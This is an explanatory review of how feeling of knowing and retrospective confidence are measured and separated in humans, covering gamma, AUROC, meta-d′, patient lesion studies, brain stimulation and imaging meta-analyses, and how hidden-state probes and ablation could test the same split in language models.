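# Feeling of knowing and confidence after answering: what their separation in humans predicts for language models

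## What are feeling of knowing and retrospective confidence, and how is their accuracy measured?

Feeling of knowing (FOK) is a person's judgement of whether they would recognise an answer they cannot recall, or retrieve it later. Retrospective confidence is a person's judgement, after answering, of how likely their answer is to be right. Psychologists study both as part of metacognition, a person's knowledge of their own thinking. Both judgements are usually better than chance but far from perfect.

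Studies of brain injury, brain imaging and behaviour suggest that feeling of knowing and retrospective confidence are partly separable in humans, so a person can lose accuracy in one and keep it in the other. Large language models also carry signals of whether they will answer a question correctly and whether they have done so. Testing whether those signals separate in the same way requires the procedures used with humans and a scoring method that works for both people and models.

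### Recall, judgement, recognition

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) began the experimental study of FOK, and researchers still use its procedure. Participants first try to answer general-information questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they don't answer correctly, they predict whether they would recognise the answer. They then take a multiple-choice test on those questions, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options for the planet. If the feeling is informative, people should pick Jupiter more often when they predicted they would recognise the answer. Hart ran the procedure twice, with 22 and 16 participants, and found the predictions relatively accurate both times.

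The procedure works because recognition is a more sensitive test than recall. A recall test scores all missed questions the same, whether the person half remembers the answer or never knew it, and the multiple-choice test reveals some of that difference.

Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, asked 32 undergraduates questions until each had missed 21. The students then saw the missed questions three at a time and chose the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise, which gave a ranking from strongest to weakest FOK. On the four-option recognition test, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The average correlation between FOK and recognition was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nelson and colleagues describe this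 middling accuracy as the standard finding.

Some of the shortfall comes from the test. A person who knows nothing about a question will still guess the right option a quarter of the time, and another may find it by ruling out the wrong ones. These successes are unrelated to the feeling of knowing, so they weaken its measured relation to test performance. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried a second test, in which they flashed the correct answer on a screen for longer and longer until the student could read it. A stronger FOK went with slightly fewer flashes. But the students who predicted this test well were not reliably the ones who predicted recognition well, so a person's measured FOK accuracy can depend on which test is used.

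"Not recalled" also covers both giving no answer and giving a wrong one, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Nelson and Narens (1990) write in *Metamemory* that college students typically report a stronger FOK for questions they answered wrongly than for questions they left blank, although they later recognise the correct answers equally often. Researchers dispute whether the feeling rests on some trace of the missing answer or on cues such as a familiar-sounding question.

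### Confidence after answering, and judgements of learning

Retrospective confidence is simpler to measure. The participant answers, then rates their confidence in the answer. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reproduces the scale that Peirce and Jastrow used in the nineteenth century. It ran from 0, for no preference between the two possible answers, to 3, for as much confidence as one could have about such faint sensations. Some later experimenters replaced the rating with a bet. Participants stake money on their answer and lose the stake if it is wrong, which gives them a reason to reveal how confident they really are.

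A third judgement, the judgement of learning (JOL), comes earlier than either of these. It is a prediction, made during study, of whether one will remember an item later. Someone learning the word pair "digit–hungry" might estimate the chance that "digit" will bring back "hungry" in a test at the end of the session. JOLs and FOKs are both prospective judgements, meaning that people make them before the performance they are judging. However, Nelson and Narens reported that the various prospective judgements correlate only weakly with one another, and took this as a sign that people may be monitoring somewhat different aspects of memory in each. A result for JOLs is therefore weak evidence about FOK.

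FOK also differs from retrospective confidence in that it concerns questions the person has not yet answered correctly, rather than answers already given. Nelson and Narens describe a case in which this difference alone makes the two judgments diverge. A person who has two plausible answers in mind but may give only one will have low confidence in it, because the other could be right. If they then learn that their answer was wrong, their FOK may be high, because the answer they held back must be right. Recall data offer some support for this. On a second attempt with no further study, people correctly answered 29% of the questions they had first answered wrongly and 5% of those they had left blank. Low confidence and a high FOK about the same question can therefore come from the same state of memory, without two mechanisms.

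### Object level and meta level

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Nelson and Narens's framework. They divide the mind's work into an object level, where ordinary processes such as searching memory happen, and a meta level, which holds a model of those processes. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops a process. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

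FOK and retrospective confidence are both forms of monitoring, but they inform different decisions. FOK helps people decide whether to keep searching for an answer. In the experiment by Nelson and colleagues, people searched longer before giving up on a question when their FOK was stronger. Retrospective confidence helps people decide whether to give an answer they have already found. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, use the example of an exam that penalises wrong answers and lets students leave blanks. If two students have equal knowledge, the one who can better tell which of their answers are wrong will score higher.

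Nelson and Narens wanted psychologists to treat introspective reports as behaviour to check against performance, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to find out where it distorts, rather than trusting the image as an astronomer does. The reports don't have to describe internal processes accurately for this approach to work, which is a large part of why it can also be applied to machines.

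### Monitoring accuracy is not calibration

Monitoring accuracy is how well a set of judgements separates right answers from wrong ones. It is easily confused with calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on about 60% of those days.

An example from Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, shows that good calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can occur separately. A person answers 60% of a set of questions correctly. She rates each of her right answers 90% likely to be correct and each of her wrong answers 80%. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident, but her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones. A second person with the same score who rates every answer 60% is perfectly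 calibrated, but her ratings are useless for identifying her errors.

Some common scores mix the two properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that lower is better. The first person scores 0.262 and the second 0.240. By this measure the person who cannot tell any of her answers apart comes out ahead. Fleming and Lau give the standard way of splitting the score into its parts:

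Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Resolution here is the degree to which right and wrong answers receive different ratings. Both people are right 60% of the time, so both have an outcome variance of 0.240. To this, the first person's score adds 0.262 for poor calibration and subtracts 0.240 for resolution, while both terms are zero for the second person. Claims that FOK and retrospective confidence are separable are mostly about monitoring accuracy, so a measure that leaves out calibration is better for testing them.

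### Gamma and AUROC

The usual measure in memory research is the gamma correlation. It compares every item the person got right with every item they got wrong and counts how often the right one had the higher rating.

Suppose a participant in Hart's procedure gives FOK ratings from 1 to 5 to six questions. On the later test she recognises the answers to three of them, which she had rated 5, 4 and 2. She fails on the other three, which she had rated 3, 2 and 1. That makes nine pairs:

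| Rating of recognised item | Against 3 | Against 2 | Against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| 4 | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| 2 | discordant | tied | concordant |

A pair is concordant when the recognised item has the higher rating and discordant when it has the lower. Gamma is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the sum of the two:

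gamma = (7 − 1) / (7 + 1) = 0.75

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. The tied pair drops out altogether.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the same pairs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (7 + 0.5) / 9 = 0.83

Here 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve in the name is drawn by moving a threshold down the rating scale. If ratings of 4 and above count as "will recognise", the participant correctly predicts two of her three recognised items, with no false alarms. At 3 and above, she still predicts two, with one false alarm, and at 2 and above, she predicts all three, with two false alarms. The curve plots the share of recognised items she predicts at each threshold against the share of unrecognised items that are false alarms, and the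 area under it is again 0.83.

Without ties, gamma equals twice the AUROC minus 1, as Higham and Higham prove. Here that formula gives 0.67 instead of 0.75, and the tie accounts for the whole difference. This matters because coarse rating scales produce many ties. For one invented set of 50 items, Higham and Higham get a gamma of 0.904 when they sort the ratings into ten bins, 0.915 when they sort the same ratings into five, and 0.932 with two. In simulations where they knew the true value, gamma calculated from the AUROC was closer to it in 31 of 36 conditions than gamma calculated by the traditional count of pairs.

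Gamma's second weakness is that a general tendency to give high or low ratings can shift it, even when the person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed. Fleming and Lau warn that a difference in gamma between two groups may therefore reflect a difference in caution. This matters when comparing patients with healthy volunteers, since an injury might easily make people more or less hesitant. In theory, AUROC does not have this problem.

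### Correcting for task performance

Both measures of monitoring accuracy still depend on how well people do the task. If someone has to choose between two options on a screen too dim to see, half of the answers will be right by luck, and the person cannot tell which. As the task gets easier, right and wrong answers begin to differ in the evidence behind them, and confidence can reflect that difference. AUROC then rises even though the person's self-monitoring has not improved.

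Gamma depends on task performance, although Vuorre and Metcalfe recount that Thomas Nelson recommended it in 1984 partly because he thought it did not. Brain damage often harms memory, so a patient's poor FOK accuracy may be a by-product of poor memory. The same confound affects comparisons between tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* points out that monitoring accuracy can seem correlated across two domains merely because people who perform well in one also perform well in the other.

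One remedy is to hold performance constant. In a perceptual experiment that Fleming and Dolan describe, the researchers continually adjusted the difficulty so that every participant answered correctly about 71% of the time. People still differed considerably in monitoring accuracy.

The other remedy is the meta-d′ ratio, which builds on a measure from *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012). It starts from d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart. The theory behind d′ assumes that each stimulus gives the observer a noisy amount of evidence, and that the amounts for each kind of stimulus form a bell curve. The further apart the two curves are relative to their width, the larger the d′. Given d′ and the observer's bias towards one response, the theory also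 predicts how well confidence would separate right from wrong answers if the observer used all of that evidence when rating confidence.

Maniscalco and Lau run the calculation backwards. They take the confidence ratings a person actually gave and work out what d′ an ideal rater would have needed to produce them. That value is meta-d′. Dividing it by the person's real d′ gives the ratio:

meta-d′ ratio = meta-d′ / d′

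If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between the decision and the confidence rating, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean no loss.

The ratio becomes erratic when d′ is small, so some researchers subtract d′ from meta-d′ or take the logarithm of the ratio. It also cannot show why a person scores low. Someone whose idea of "fairly sure" drifts from trial to trial can get the same value as someone whose confidence draws on noisier evidence than the decision did. And because the ratio is defined for tasks with two choices, it cannot be applied without changes to Hart's four-option test or to open-ended questions, which make up much of what people ask language models. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examines 17 measures, ten of which adjust a raw score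 for task performance by a ratio or a subtraction. None of these has replaced gamma in memory research, so results on FOK and results on retrospective confidence are often in different units.

### Tokens, hidden states and probes

Computing AUROC takes only a score for each item and a record of which items were answered correctly, so it works for a language model without modification. Understanding where a model's score comes from requires some background on how these models work.

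A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. By the time the model has finished an answer, that answer is part of the model's input.

A language model processes text through a stack of stages called layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, called a hidden state. The numbers have no labels, so to find out whether they hold information about correctness, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts whether the model's answer is right. The researcher gives the model many questions with known answers, saves the hidden states and marks each answer right or wrong. A linear probe, the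 simplest common kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the sum tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researcher then checks whether this still holds on questions not used in training.

A pre-answer probe uses the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer, and a post-answer probe uses it once the answer is complete. These probes match the human judgements in timing but differ from them in two ways. First, people give FOK judgements about answers they failed to recall, whereas a language model will usually write something whether or not it has the fact, so a pre-answer probe is closer to a prospective judgement in general than to FOK in particular. Second, a probe is the researcher's instrument, fitted using an answer key. A high AUROC shows that the information is present in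 the hidden state, but not whether the model uses it. Stated confidence, the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is, is closer to a person's rating.

### Dissociation, and three claims about people

Neuropsychologists argue for separate mechanisms mainly from dissociations. In a single dissociation, damage impairs judgement A and spares judgement B. A double dissociation adds a second case, in which damage elsewhere impairs B and spares A. This is stronger evidence, because a single dissociation may only mean that A is more demanding than B. Researchers can try something similar in a language model through ablation, in which they remove a component, or a direction in the hidden states, and see which abilities fail.

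Three claims about humans are worth testing in this way. The anatomical claim concerns the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. Fleming and Dolan proposed that accurate retrospective confidence depends on its lateral parts, towards the sides of the head, and that prospective judgements may depend on its medial parts, along the midline between the hemispheres.

If FOK and retrospective confidence draw on different mechanisms, they may also differ in domain generality, which is how far monitoring accuracy carries over from one kind of task or subject matter to another. In 2012 this was still largely conjecture, and Fleming and Dolan listed the generality of metacognitive accuracy among their open questions.

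Clinical studies suggest that brain damage can impair either judgement and leave the other intact. Fleming and Dolan cite one study in which patients with medial prefrontal damage had less accurate FOK but still accurate retrospective confidence, and another in which inaccurate retrospective confidence was associated mainly with lateral damage. If both findings are sound, they form a double dissociation.

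## Can brain damage impair one judgement and spare the other?

Brain damage seems able to impair FOK while sparing retrospective confidence. Two studies found this pattern in patients with damage near the midline of the prefrontal cortex. Evidence for the reverse, impaired confidence with spared FOK, comes mainly from one study of memory for famous faces. The patient groups were small, and later work has made it less clear that FOK depends on medial areas and retrospective confidence on lateral ones.

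### Korsakoff's syndrome

Long-term alcohol abuse and poor nutrition can cause Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people severely unable to form new memories. If these patients have inaccurate FOK, poor memory alone might explain it. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group with equally poor memory but different brain damage.

Shimamura and Squire (1986) made that comparison by testing Korsakoff patients alongside other people with amnesia. As Fleming and Dolan recount, the two groups did equally well on the recognition test, but the Korsakoff patients' FOK judgements were less accurate. Amnesia alone therefore doesn't seem to make FOK judgements inaccurate.

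The likely explanation is that Korsakoff patients have further damage that other amnesic patients lack. Amnesia usually goes with damage to the inner parts of the temporal lobes or to structures deep in the middle of the brain. Korsakoff patients also lose a lot of tissue from the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. Later researchers found that people with frontal damage but no amnesia could also judge their own memory poorly. By contrast, the patients with temporal lobe lesions in Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, had poor delayed recall, but the accuracy of their confidence was normal.

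Korsakoff's syndrome damages several brain regions at once, including the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, so studying it can't establish which region matters for FOK. The comparison with other amnesic patients also measured only FOK. Showing that FOK and confidence after answering are separable requires measuring both in the same patients.

### Fourteen patients with frontal damage

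Schnyer, Verfaellie and colleagues (2004), in *A role for right medial prefrontal cortex in accurate feeling-of-knowing judgments*, collected both judgements from 14 patients with frontal damage. The patients studied sentences and later tried to recall words from them. In a task of this kind, someone might study "The farmer sold his horse" and later be asked for the last word.

The patients' confidence in the words they recalled was accurate, but their FOK for words they had failed to recall was not. Schnyer and colleagues then compared brain scans of the patients with the clearest FOK impairment and found that their lesions overlapped in the lower part of the right medial prefrontal cortex. In a follow-up article, *The Role of VMPC in Metamemorial Judgments of Content Retrievability*, Schnyer, Nicholls and Verfaellie (2005) interpreted the finding as a sign that this ventromedial area plays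 a critical part in judging whether information can be retrieved.

However, the patients also had worse memories than healthy people, which could produce the same pattern. FOK is only useful if some of the answers a person can't recall have left a trace and others haven't. If damage wipes out most of the traces, there is less for FOK to detect. Confidence in the words a patient does recall is less affected, because there is still an answer to judge. Memory loss could therefore lower FOK accuracy and leave confidence accurate, without any damage to monitoring. Fleming and Dolan report that the drop in memory performance could not by itself account for the FOK impairment, which counts against this explanation. But a statistical adjustment in a group of 14 is less convincing than a comparison between people with equally good memories.

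Another problem is that patients with poor recall produce few words, so researchers have few confidence ratings from which to estimate accuracy. With fewer ratings, they are more likely to miss a real impairment and conclude that confidence is intact.

### Medial damage with normal recognition

Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) studied FOK in patients with medial prefrontal damage. According to Fleming and Dolan, the patients did as well as the control group on recognition and their confidence was intact, but their FOK was less accurate. A general loss of memory is therefore a poor explanation for their inaccurate FOK. This makes the study the best evidence that damage can impair FOK selectively.

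It is less helpful in locating the damage responsible. These patients' lesions overlapped in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is higher up the midline than the ventromedial area that Schnyer and colleagues identified. Both areas are medial, but they have different connections, so the two studies agree on the location only broadly. The two groups of patients may have had damage to separate parts of one network, or the overlap found in one of the studies may be misleading.

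The same two researchers also studied error detection in a simple task. *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction* (Modirrousta and Fellows, 2008) compared five patients with dorsal medial damage to 19 healthy people on four measures of error processing. The damage disrupted the rapid prediction of errors, but the patients could still report their errors after making them. This fits with the idea that dorsal medial cortex matters more before a response than after it. It is only indirect evidence about the feeling of knowing, because noticing that one has pressed the wrong key is very different from judging whether one would recognise a forgotten name.

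### The reverse pattern, with famous faces

The reverse pattern, impaired confidence with spared FOK, would be evidence that FOK isn't simply the harder judgement. Pannu, Kaszniak and Rapcsak (2005) tested both judgements in patients with frontal damage, using famous faces instead of newly learned sentences. The patients' retrospective confidence was less accurate than healthy people's, but their FOK was not.

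Fleming and Dolan link these confidence impairments mainly to lateral damage, which goes further than Pannu and colleagues did. The behavioural result is reasonably clear, but it is only weak evidence that lateral damage was the cause.

The two groups of patients behind the apparent double dissociation also judged different kinds of memory. One group judged words they had learned in the laboratory, and the other judged faces they might have known for decades. A single monitoring mechanism might therefore still explain both results.

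If the same mechanism serves both judgements and frontal damage weakens it, the weakness will be most visible in the more demanding judgement. That may be FOK for recently learned sentences and confidence for famous faces, where several people may look alike and a wrong name can feel right. Each study would then find a different impairment, even if the patients in both had the same problem.

A single study could test this explanation by giving the same questions to patients with medial damage and patients with lateral damage, and collecting both judgements from everyone. If the medial group did worse on FOK and the lateral group did worse on confidence, difficulty could not explain the result, because the harder judgement would be harder for both groups. None of the patient studies described here has this design.

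### Judgements before and after a decision

A more recent study, *Prospective and Retrospective Metacognitive Abilities and Their Association with Impaired Self-awareness* (Yoshida, Sawamura and colleagues, 2023), comes closer because it compared the two kinds of judgement in the same people, on the same trials and with the same rating scale. It analysed data from 95 healthy controls and 25 patients with traumatic brain injury, which is damage caused by an outside force such as a fall or a car crash. Half of the patients had been injured more than 13 years earlier.

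Participants completed 192 trials of a perceptual task. On each trial, they first saw two numbers, such as 7 and 10, which were the numbers of dots they would have to compare. They rated how likely they were to get the trial right, from 1 ("certainly wrong") to 4 ("certainly correct"). Two circles containing those numbers of dots then appeared for 0.3 seconds, and participants chose the circle with more dots. Finally, they rated their confidence in the choice on the same scale.

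The patients chose correctly on 79% of trials and the controls on 89%. To allow for this difference, Yoshida and colleagues used the meta-d′ ratio, which they calculated separately for the predictions and the confidence ratings:

| Judgement | Patients' ratio compared with controls' | 95% interval for the difference | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the choice | about 0.13 lower | 0.02 to 0.24 lower | 0.018 |
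| Confidence after the choice | about 0.04 lower | 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher | 0.48 |

At first sight, this looks like a single dissociation. The patients' predictions were less accurate than the controls', but the two groups did not clearly differ in confidence. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the patients had a particular problem with prediction.

However, the table doesn't show that the injury affected prediction more than confidence. One difference was statistically significant and the other wasn't, but the two intervals overlap considerably. The right test is for an interaction, meaning that the gap between patients and controls is larger for one judgement than for the other. Yoshida and colleagues ran that test and found no significant interaction (p = 0.198). Their results are compatible with a selective impairment of prediction or with a mild impairment of both judgements that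 happened to be easier to detect in one.

The study also had too few participants to distinguish between these possibilities. Yoshida and colleagues chose their sample size to detect group differences of 1.05 to 1.40 standard deviations, based on earlier work with brain-injured patients. They found differences of 0.54 standard deviations for prediction and 0.16 for confidence. Showing that two modest differences differ from each other takes many more people than detecting one large difference.

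The predictions also differ considerably from FOK. Participants knew the numbers of dots in advance, and 7 against 10 is obviously easier than 15 against 16. A person could therefore make useful predictions by judging the difficulty of each trial, without knowing anything about their own abilities. Healthy participants' predictions forecast success about as well as a simple measure of difficulty did, while the patients' predictions did worse than that measure. The injury may have made it harder for the patients to turn the numbers into a forecast. If so, the result is little evidence about whether they could sense a forgotten answer.

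For the same reason, the meta-d′ ratio means something different for the two judgements. People can use the evidence behind their choice when they rate their confidence, but they make predictions before the dots appear. Both groups had much lower ratios for prediction than for confidence, as one would expect even from people with perfect insight into their own abilities.

Another result suggests that the two judgements have different consequences. Yoshida and colleagues asked the patients to rate their everyday abilities and behaviour, and compared the answers with ratings from a relative or clinician. Patients whose confidence was less informative tended to overestimate themselves more, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.45 on two questionnaires. For prediction, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.08. Everyday self-awareness may therefore depend more on monitoring what one has just done than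 on predicting what one will do. But correlations from 25 people are imprecise, and the researchers report no test of whether the correlations for confidence differed from those for prediction.

Other research makes it doubtful that confidence generally survives this kind of injury. *Impaired Metacognition and Reduced Neural Signals of Decision Confidence in Adults* cites three studies in which people with traumatic brain injury had impaired retrospective confidence in memory tasks. The intact confidence of Yoshida's patients may depend on the dot task or on which patients took part. Traumatic injuries vary so much between patients that an average can hide severe impairment in a few of them.

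### Stimulating the healthy brain

Researchers can also briefly change activity in a chosen part of a healthy person's brain by applying a magnetic pulse or a weak electric current through the scalp. This avoids some of the problems with studying patients, whose lesions often cover several areas and whose brains may have reorganised over many years. It can also show whether an area influences a judgement or is only active at the same time.

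Chua and Ahmed's results in *Electrical stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex improves memory monitoring* don't fit neatly with the proposal that medial areas support prospective judgements and lateral areas support retrospective ones. Using a version of Hart's procedure, they found that participants' feeling-of-knowing judgements became more accurate when they directed electrical current at the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the upper outer part of the frontal lobes. Under that proposal, this area should matter mainly for confidence after answering.

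*Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence* (2025) presents the reverse problem, because stimulation targeting an area outside the lateral prefrontal cortex affected a retrospective judgement. Stimulating the underside of the frontal lobes made people more confident in a perceptual task, and their confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. However, electric current spreads through the tissue around its target, so we can't tell from either experiment exactly which area was responsible.

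The main support for the lateral half of the proposal is a disputed finding from magnetic stimulation. In an experiment described by Fleming and Dolan, Rounis and colleagues (2010) used repeated pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. Participants did a perceptual task as well as before, but their ratings became less accurate than their performance would predict. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) later reported that the same type of stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex did not impair people's awareness of their own visual performance.

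A study of monkeys gives the lateral account some independent support. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that three monkeys with dorsolateral lesions had impaired monitoring of spatial memory, while three with orbitofrontal lesions did not. However, the researchers had to infer confidence from response speed.

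### How much the lesion maps can show

The anatomical claim depends heavily on lesion overlap. In this method, researchers take the patients with a particular impairment, overlay their brain scans and look for the area that most of them have damaged. But strokes, tumours and head injuries all affect some areas more often than others, so an area may be damaged in most of the impaired patients simply because it is damaged in most patients, impaired or not. The overlap is only informative if patients without the impairment usually have that area intact.

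Lesion-symptom mapping includes this comparison. For each small location in the brain, researchers compare the scores of patients who have damage there with the scores of patients who don't. Thousands of comparisons would otherwise produce many false positives, so each result has to pass a strict threshold, and passing it requires many patients.

Yoshida and colleagues looked for brain locations where damage went with less accurate judgements, using the 22 patients who had usable scans. No single location passed the statistical threshold. When they grouped the locations into larger regions, which reduces the number of comparisons, they found three regions, all in the left prefrontal cortex, where damage went with less accurate confidence. They found none for prediction, although prediction was the judgement on which the patients as a group had done worse. Both results can be true, since a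 few patients with left prefrontal damage may have had inaccurate confidence while the rest were normal. But the analysis covered only areas where at least four patients had damage, and Yoshida and colleagues call it exploratory and warn that it probably had low statistical power.

The locations of these regions give mixed support to the idea of a lateral system for confidence. One was in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which fits the idea. But the region with the strongest association was in the orbitofrontal cortex, only about 6 millimetres from the midline, which is much closer to the medial area that Schnyer and colleagues linked to FOK than to the side of the head.

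The behavioural evidence is stronger than the anatomical evidence. The results from patients with medial damage and normal recognition make it likely that an injury can impair FOK without making confidence equally less accurate. The evidence for the opposite impairment needs to be replicated, preferably in patients who judge the same material as a group with impaired FOK. Because the groups are so small, "spared" means only that researchers did not detect an impairment, and there could still be one too small for them to detect.

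## Does brain imaging show two systems or one shared network?

Brain imaging mostly points to a shared network. FOK and retrospective confidence engage many of the same regions, and their differences don't divide neatly into medial regions for FOK and lateral regions for confidence. However, most imaging studies look for activity that rises or falls with how confident people feel, and few examine what makes that confidence accurate. The results of those few fit the proposed medial-lateral split better, but they compare judgements about different kinds of task.

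### The reasoning behind the proposal

Fleming and Dolan had reasons beyond the lesion results for linking prospective judgements to medial prefrontal cortex and retrospective ones to lateral prefrontal cortex. The ventromedial part is strongly connected to memory structures in the temporal lobes and is involved in imagining the future, both of which could help someone predict what they will remember. They compared the lateral and foremost parts to a performance monitor, which holds information about the decision a person has just made so that the person can comment on it.

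They also noted that imaging studies had found activity in both medial and lateral prefrontal cortex when people judged their own memory. The proposal is therefore about which area makes each judgement accurate, not which area is active, and most imaging studies don't test that.

Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. A reading from one region means little by itself, so researchers compare readings between two tasks or two kinds of response, and the results depend heavily on which comparison they choose.

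### Both judgements in the same people

Chua, Schacter and Sperling (2009), in *Neural Correlates of Metamemory*, made one of the few direct comparisons. They scanned 20 young adults but analyzed only the 13 who gave enough responses of each kind.

Before the scan, participants saw each of 270 faces three times alone and once with a first name. In the scanner, they saw each face again and indicated whether they knew the name or, if not, whether they had high or low confidence that they would recognise it later. They then chose from three names and, on about two thirds of trials, rated their confidence in the choice. On some trials they rated how pleasant the face was, which served as a control because it required a personal judgement but not memory.

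Both judgements were weakly related to accuracy. Participants chose the right name 54% of the time after a high FOK and 43% after a low one. They were right 52% of the time when their confidence was high and 40% when it was low.

During both judgements, the middle and rear of the cingulate cortex, which runs along the brain's midline, were more active than when participants chose a name or rated a face. So was the area around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. A ventral medial prefrontal region was also more active during both judgements than when participants chose a name, which does not fit well with the idea that medial prefrontal cortex serves prospective judgements in particular. But this region was no more active than when participants rated faces, so it may not be specific to monitoring memory. Chua and colleagues suggest that it helps people make judgements that refer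 to themselves.

The differences between the judgements were mostly outside the prefrontal cortex. Activity was higher during FOK judgements in the hippocampus, which is central to memory, in the fusiform gyrus, which helps people process faces, and in the medial parietal cortex. Only one region, in the lower left prefrontal cortex, was more active during confidence judgements. Chua and colleagues suggest that activity differs because people judging their FOK are still examining the face and searching for fragments of the name, whereas people rating their confidence have finished searching. If so, both judgements could come from the same monitoring process using different information.

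Two lateral prefrontal regions were more active when feeling of knowing was high than when it was low, but their activity did not vary with confidence. If lateral prefrontal cortex mainly served retrospective judgements, one might expect the opposite.

The design leaves other explanations open. Participants took longer to judge their FOK (1.6 seconds on average) than to rate their confidence (1.1 seconds). By the time they rated their confidence, they had also seen the face two more times in the scanner, and brain responses often shrink when a picture is repeated. Participants also tried to recall the name during the FOK step, which may account for some of the extra activity. Chua and colleagues argue that repetition can't be the whole explanation, because activity in some of these regions also varied with the strength of the FOK. They doubt that recall explains it either, because some regions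 were more active during FOK than during recognition, but no more active during FOK than during confidence judgements. These arguments are reasonable, but they are based on data from only 13 people.

### Pooling the studies

Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, combined 47 imaging studies of metacognition, 30 of them about memory. Each study had reported the coordinates of its peaks of activity, or foci. Vaccaro and Fleming blurred each focus to allow for uncertainty about its location, then looked for places where foci from different studies clustered more than they would if scattered through the brain at random. They ran this analysis separately for prospective and retrospective judgements about memory:

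| Judgement | Studies | Foci | Where the foci clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective | 14 | 232 | Posterior medial frontal cortex, left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, right insula |
| Retrospective | 17 | 287 | Parahippocampal cortex on both sides, left inferior frontal gyrus |

The insula is a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the parahippocampal cortex lies next to the hippocampus. The inferior frontal gyrus is on the lower side of the frontal lobe.

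The prospective map has a medial cluster and a lateral one nearly as large, so the two maps don't show a split between medial and lateral regions. The retrospective map's only prefrontal cluster is lateral, but it is the smallest of the six clusters, and its peak is only about 13 millimetres from the prospective map's lateral peak. The foci for retrospective judgements clustered mainly in the temporal lobes, which the proposal doesn't mention.

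Even the medial cluster matches the proposal only loosely. Fleming and Dolan report that an earlier study found more activity in a ventromedial location during accurate FOK judgements, but the cluster's peak is more than 5 centimetres above that location. The peak is closer to the dorsal area that one of the lesion studies associated with inaccurate FOK.

Differences between the maps also don't necessarily reflect differences between the judgements. As with Yoshida and colleagues' patients, a significant result for one judgement but not the other doesn't show that the two differ, and Vaccaro and Fleming report no test comparing the two sets of studies. They note that a meta-analysis of this kind usually needs at least 17 to 20 experiments to be reliable. The prospective map is based on fewer than that and the retrospective map on barely enough, so a missing cluster is weak evidence that a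 region isn't involved.

The prospective map also combined studies of FOK with studies of judgements of learning, and both maps combined several kinds of comparison between conditions. The right parahippocampal cortex appears on the retrospective map, but less than 5 millimetres from that peak, Chua and colleagues found a region that was more active than in the control tasks during FOK judgements but not during confidence judgements. The same small area can therefore look prospective or retrospective, depending on the tasks and comparisons researchers choose.

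Fleming co-wrote the original proposal, but in 2018 he and Vaccaro called the direct imaging evidence for a distinction surprisingly limited. They wrote that the differences in Chua and colleagues' study may be "of degree rather than of kind".

### Being confident and being accurate

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis looked for brain activity that varies with confidence, for example by comparing trials on which a person felt sure with those on which the same person felt unsure. This method can identify regions involved in feeling or reporting confidence, but researchers can learn little from it about how well people monitor themselves. Suppose a participant is always more confident about young faces but no better at naming them. The scan would clearly show a region that tracks his confidence, even though his confidence would not help distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones.

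Activity in a region may also seem to follow confidence when it actually follows speed or difficulty, because people usually answer easy questions faster and with more confidence. Vaccaro and Fleming say they couldn't rule this out. In *Neural correlates of metacognitive monitoring during episodic and semantic retrieval*, Elman, Klostermann and colleagues (2012) found activity in the lower part of the posterior parietal cortex when people had a strong FOK. That result doesn't show whether people with more activity there have more accurate FOK.

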